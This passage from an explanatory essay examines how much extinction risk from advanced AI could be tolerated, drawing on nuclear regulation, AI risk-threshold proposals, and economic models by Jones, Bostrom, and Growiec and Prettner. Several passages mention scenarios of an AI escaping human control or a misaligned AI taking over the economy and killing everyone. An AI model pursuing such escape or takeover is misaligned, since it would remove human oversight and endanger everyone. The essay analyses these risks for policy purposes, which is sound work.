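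No calculation could show that a risk is below 1 in a quadrillion unless the chance of model error were also tiny, so in practice, meeting that limit would require proof that the disaster can't happen. Nuclear regulators sometimes ask for something close to that. In its 2026 draft, ONR expects operators to show that the sequence of events behind the largest releases of radioactivity is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. HSE goes further and believes that society rejects some risks because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". If extinction is one of those risks, HSE's framework provides no numerical limit for it.

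Most published p(doom) estimates exceed every limit in the table, so the choice of limit makes no difference for them. Even Ord's estimate of one in ten over a century, which implies a much lower yearly risk than Hubinger's, is about ten times the most lenient limit. The choice matters only for someone who puts the total risk below about 1% a century.

Developers could not meet the limit by averaging the risk from a few dangerous years over a long, safer future. In its draft, ONR accepts that some work, such as dismantling an old plant, raises the risk for a while. But it tells inspectors not to accept a justification that relies solely on averaging the risk over a longer period, and to be wary of operators who keep extending the period of higher risk.

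### Turning a number into a rule for AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote the first full treatment of risk thresholds for AI. They propose a method for setting a limit but don't propose a number. A company or regulator first decides how much risk of a given harm is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from what an AI system can do to the harm. The model shows what level of capability would push the risk over the limit, and developers use that level day to day as their capability threshold. The model also shows which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit.

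Suppose an AI model is allowed to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack (all figures here are invented). Five groups a year attempt such an attack, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. A model that raises each group's chance to 1 in 20,000 adds 2 in 10,000 to the yearly total, twice the limit. If safeguards cut that addition by three quarters, it falls to 0.5 in 10,000, and its developer can release the model.

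A limit that covers only part of the danger must be lower than one that covers all of it. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches. Regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. An AI company that checks biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control separately would likewise need a lower limit for each than for all three combined.

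Campos and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, propose a similar chain. They would state the limit as probability times severity per year or, where severity is hard to measure, as the probability of a described scenario. For example, the limit could be a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Each capability level that triggers concern then has a matching target for how well the safeguards must work. They want regulators to set the limit through a democratic process. Until then, they say, companies should publish their own limits and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

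Existing commitments don't go this far. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The text let them define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors, so a company could keep the promise without naming a probability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks based on capabilities. OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds", although they described what a model could do. In 2025 Campos and colleagues found that no developer explicitly stated how much risk it would tolerate. Each company's tolerance was implicit in its choice of safeguards, so outsiders could hardly tell what it was.

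The European Union's AI Act comes a little closer by requiring risk management for the most powerful general-purpose models to consider both the severity and the probability of harm. But the figure it uses to identify those models, 10^25 operations, measures the amount of computation used to train them.

### Objections to a numeric limit

Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating the risk as the main argument against a limit. They point out that there are few past accidents and little theory to draw on, and that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers. They reply that companies can rely mainly on capability thresholds while they collect data on near misses and small-scale harm and improve their risk models.

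Nuclear engineers don't have 100,000 years of reactor data either. They estimate how often a disaster will happen by combining the recorded failure rates of individual parts, and Campos and colleagues want AI developers to adopt the same techniques. These include event trees, which follow an initial failure forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which work backward from a disaster to its causes. This approach is reasonable for biological weapons, where experts can at least list the steps an attacker must take. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because nobody has a comparable list of the ways a system more capable than people might escape human control.

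A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this but note that a limit fixed in advance at least stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, companies bring in outside assessors, and different people estimate different steps. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge the idea, the acquisition of the agent, its growth, its formulation and its release. Splitting the work makes it harder for any one assessor to aim for a particular total. But it doesn't remove a bias they all share, and if each of the five halves their estimate, the combined probability falls by a factor of 32.

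Other critics argue that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to foresee or be held responsible for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already face this problem, since causing a harm is not enough to make someone liable for it. Regulators would have to specify which harms count. A limit is easiest to defend where a single event could do enormous damage and no other company is involved between the developer and the harm. An AI that escaped its developer's control and killed everyone would meet both conditions.

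AI companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model. Without a stated limit, they make that value judgement where nobody else can see it. This is a reason to set one, even though some people also doubt that a society could agree on a number, given how much people differ over the value of a life or of future generations.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release. This is similar to nuclear practice. ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024) describes the British nuclear targets as reference levels, not legal limits. HSE calls its criteria guidelines, and the NRC issued its safety goals as a policy statement without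 the force of regulation. Under ONR's 2026 draft, an old plant whose risk is above the upper level may keep running if its operator can't reasonably reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to do so later.

Unlike a nuclear operator, which has to persuade an inspector who can shut the plant, an AI company that sets its own threshold and treats it as one consideration among several has to persuade only itself. This is why Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the limit.

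A regulator that took the job would still have to decide whether to copy a limit from elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues say that most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries. The NRC compared nuclear power with coal, and because both generate electricity, it could assume that their benefits were much the same. AI has no comparable alternative, and its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that regulators may have to weigh the harms of AI directly against its benefits.

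## The case for weighing the risk against the benefits

If advanced AI could cure deadly diseases, refusing to build it would also lead to deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day. Considering only the harm AI might do would be like judging surgery only by how many patients die on the operating table. On this view, the highest tolerable risk is the level at which expected losses equal expected gains, which could be far higher than a nuclear regulator would allow.

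In one online discussion, a participant was willing to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction from each new model in OpenAI's GPT series, partly because AI might cure ageing and prevent other catastrophes. Another replied that this meant 800,000 deaths in expectation, even without counting future generations. That is a shocking number, but more people than that ordinarily die every five days, so a model that brought the end of disease and ageing forward by a week would save more than 800,000 people. Few models, if any, would do so much, however, and the risk would recur with every release, reaching about 1 in 500 after twenty models. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the size of the benefits, which economists have tried to calculate.

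### Riches and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing it is therefore an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. A year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption as people grow richer, and they should stop using AI once it is worth ten years' consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is already 12%, so they should never start.

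How soon people should stop using AI depends on their risk aversion, which in these models means how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. People then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, they stop after four and a half years, become 57% richer and accept a 4% chance of extinction.

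Most economic studies use values of risk aversion above 1, at which welfare has an upper limit however much people consume. In Jones's second model, where the whole risk comes at once, a risk aversion of 2 means that growth of 10% a year justifies a 4.9% chance of extinction, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%.

Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the tolerable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life aren't limited by the ceiling on consumption, and a lower risk of dying from disease directly offsets a higher risk of dying from AI. The best argument for accepting a high risk is therefore medical. It depends on AI being able to slow ageing and on there being no safer way to do so.

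### The break-even point for people alive today

Bostrom takes the medical argument furthest. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if:

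(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom does not recommend accepting such a risk, and the figure depends heavily on his assumptions. The model counts only people who are already alive and values a year of life a thousand years from now the same as next year, and its only options are launching now and never launching. If medicine added 20 years, the break-even point would fall to 33%, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. With the full 1,400 years, discounting future years at 3% a year, as Bostrom does in a later version, lowers it from 97% to about 44% by his formulas.

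The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom accepts this reading in a footnote, saying the probability can stand for the expected share of the population killed. Hardly anyone would approve of killing 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, although that would also raise average life expectancy. Jones acknowledges that his model has the same feature, and that many people think extinction should count for more.

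### From 45% to 0.001%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a model similar to Jones's but arrive at much lower limits. They compare two futures. In one, people stay in charge, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. In the other, AI takes over the running of the economy. With probability *p* its goals are misaligned and everyone dies immediately. Otherwise it serves people perfectly and consumption grows much faster. If W0 is total welfare without the takeover and WA is total welfare with aligned AI, the two futures are equally good when:

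*p* = 1 − W0/WA

If growth under AI is 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the tolerable risk is 45% at a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic. One passage in their paper misprints the risk at 1.5 as 0.0028%, but their table and later discussion give 0.28%.

The limit falls so steeply because of the ceiling on welfare. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption, C, as a multiple of what people need to survive. With risk aversion θ, the welfare from a year of life is:

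u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

At a risk aversion of 1, this becomes the logarithm of C, which can grow without limit. At 1.5 it can never exceed 2, and at 2 it can never exceed 1. If people are already close to that limit, AI can make them far richer without making them much better off, but they would still lose everything in an extinction.

How close people are to the maximum possible welfare depends on how much they consume now. Growiec and Prettner say only that consumption starts from today's level, but their results imply that this level is 47,000 times subsistence. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people would then already have 99.5% of the maximum welfare, so no amount of growth could justify even a 0.5% risk of extinction.

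This starting point is hard to believe because it would mean that someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. Growiec and Prettner may have used a yearly amount in dollars without dividing it by the cost of subsistence. If subsistence costs $1,000 a year, the right multiple is 47, and the same formulas give tolerable risks of about 68%, 9% and 1.2%. These recalculated figures do not appear in the paper.

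Jones values a year of life at six years' consumption, which is in line with the values American regulators use. The starting point of 47,000 implies much higher values. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, and with a risk aversion of 2, about 47,000 years' consumption, or nearly $2 billion at Jones's figure for American spending. The last column of the table recalculates the limits with a starting point chosen to match Jones's value.

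| Risk aversion | Published limit (47,000 times subsistence) | Recalculated with 47 times subsistence | Recalculated with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% | 7.8% |

Growiec and Prettner say their results are robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, but they varied only the growth rate, the discount rate and risk aversion, and kept the same starting point. The tolerable risk still falls as risk aversion rises, but their conclusion that it is below 1% at realistic values does not hold. Longer lives, which their calculation leaves out, would raise the tolerable risk further.

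### Building it later

These break-even points all come from comparing AI now with no AI. But many people who want to slow AI down would accept it later if it were safer. In Bostrom's reading, they include even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and want a worldwide ban. If waiting reduces the risk, a risk well below the break-even point can still be too high to take today. Jones accepts this and says that calculations like his apply once further delay would no longer help.

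Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting. With each year of delay, some people die before superintelligence can save them, but researchers have more time to make the launch safer. Waiting is worthwhile until the extra deaths outweigh the extra safety. Bostrom's formula implies waiting until the risk has fallen to about 19% if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, or to about 3% if research halves it each year. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait would be 9.4 years at the slower rate and 3.9 years at the faster one.

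Even 19% is probably too high, because the model overestimates how many people would die because of a short delay. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives an average of 40 years of remaining life. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The real rate is lower because most people alive today will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8%, and research still removing a tenth of the risk each year, the same formula implies waiting until the risk is about 6%.

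Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it directly. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. He also says a pause could backfire if work moved to less scrupulous developers or secret military programmes, or if computing power built up and made progress more sudden when the pause ended. If a delay would not make AI safer, the relevant comparison is again between developing superintelligence now and never developing it. A treatment for ageing that did not require superintelligence, however, would greatly reduce the harm of waiting.

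The economic models also imply that people should pay a great deal to reduce even a risk they would tolerate. At a risk aversion of 1, the society modelled by Growiec and Prettner would accept a 45% chance of extinction rather than go without AI, but it would also give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to eliminate a 10% chance of extinction. Jones (2025) makes a simpler calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. The break-even point is therefore the most risk that people should accept when the risk can't be reduced further, and it is too lenient a limit while the risk can still be reduced.

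### Future generations

Ord's main objection to weighing only the interests of people alive today is that extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Jones notes that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill emphasise that these generations could include trillions of people. Getting AI a few years sooner would mostly benefit people alive now, whereas extinction would end humanity's whole future.

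Delay looks much less harmful when future generations are counted. Ordinary deaths don't end humanity, so the main danger of waiting is that something else causes extinction first. Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year (an invented figure), that a successful superintelligence would remove them, and that safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year. Each year of delay then improves humanity's chance of survival until the AI risk falls to about 1%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) explores the same trade-off and finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

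Growiec and Prettner count future years, but at a 3% discount rate, a year two centuries from now has only about 0.25% of the weight of this one. Lowering the discount rate to 0.2% cuts their published limit on acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08% at a risk aversion of 1.5. But at a risk aversion of 1, it raises the limit from 45% to 88%, because consumption can then keep adding to welfare for many more centuries. Longer lives have a similar effect in Jones's 2023 model. If AI halves the death rate and the future is barely discounted, the tolerable risk exceeds 90%, since every later generation would live longer too.

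Giving more weight to future people doesn't always lower the tolerable risk of a single now-or-never gamble. Ord's argument is much stronger when humanity can wait, because later generations could still have the wealth and longer lives if AI arrived a few decades later. The main way to resist his argument is to deny that people who never exist lose anything. Bostrom leaves out future generations to isolate the interests of people now alive, but says an overall judgement would have to consider other factors.

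### Who decides, and who agreed

The people who decide may be more willing to gamble than the people whose lives are at stake. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the choice, and think their public behaviour suggests an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. By the published figures, someone with a risk aversion of 1 would accept 160 times as much risk as someone with 1.5. With a starting point of 47 times subsistence, the ratio is only about seven, but the first person would still accept a 68% risk and the second only 9%. A regulator could avoid this problem by using a value for risk aversion based on the public's choices instead of the decision-makers'.

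People would not all want the same limit either. In Jones's model, poorer people have more to gain from growth and should accept more risk than richer people with the same risk aversion. Bostrom similarly concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. A healthy 30-year-old could reasonably refuse a gamble that an 80-year-old with cancer would take, but both would die if it ended in extinction.

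Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, but nobody has asked humanity to agree to superintelligence. Some evidence of what Americans would say comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In the poll, 64% thought AI far more capable than people should never be developed, or should be developed only after developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. This includes the 30% of respondents who said never. Another 16% wanted companies to develop it in the normal way or as fast as possible.

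About 58% of respondents called an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop such AI, while 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to. People who would die waiting for a cure have not consented to a delay either, so a rule requiring everyone's consent would block a pause as well as a launch. Requiring a public decision by institutions that people accept would be more workable. Respondents' preferred decision-makers included international scientific organisations and national regulators, and the companies developing AI ranked fourth.

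The poll can't be used to set the limit, because it didn't include a question about what chance of extinction people would accept. Someone who wants proof of safety first might accept a risk of 1 in 100, or might insist on 1 in a million.
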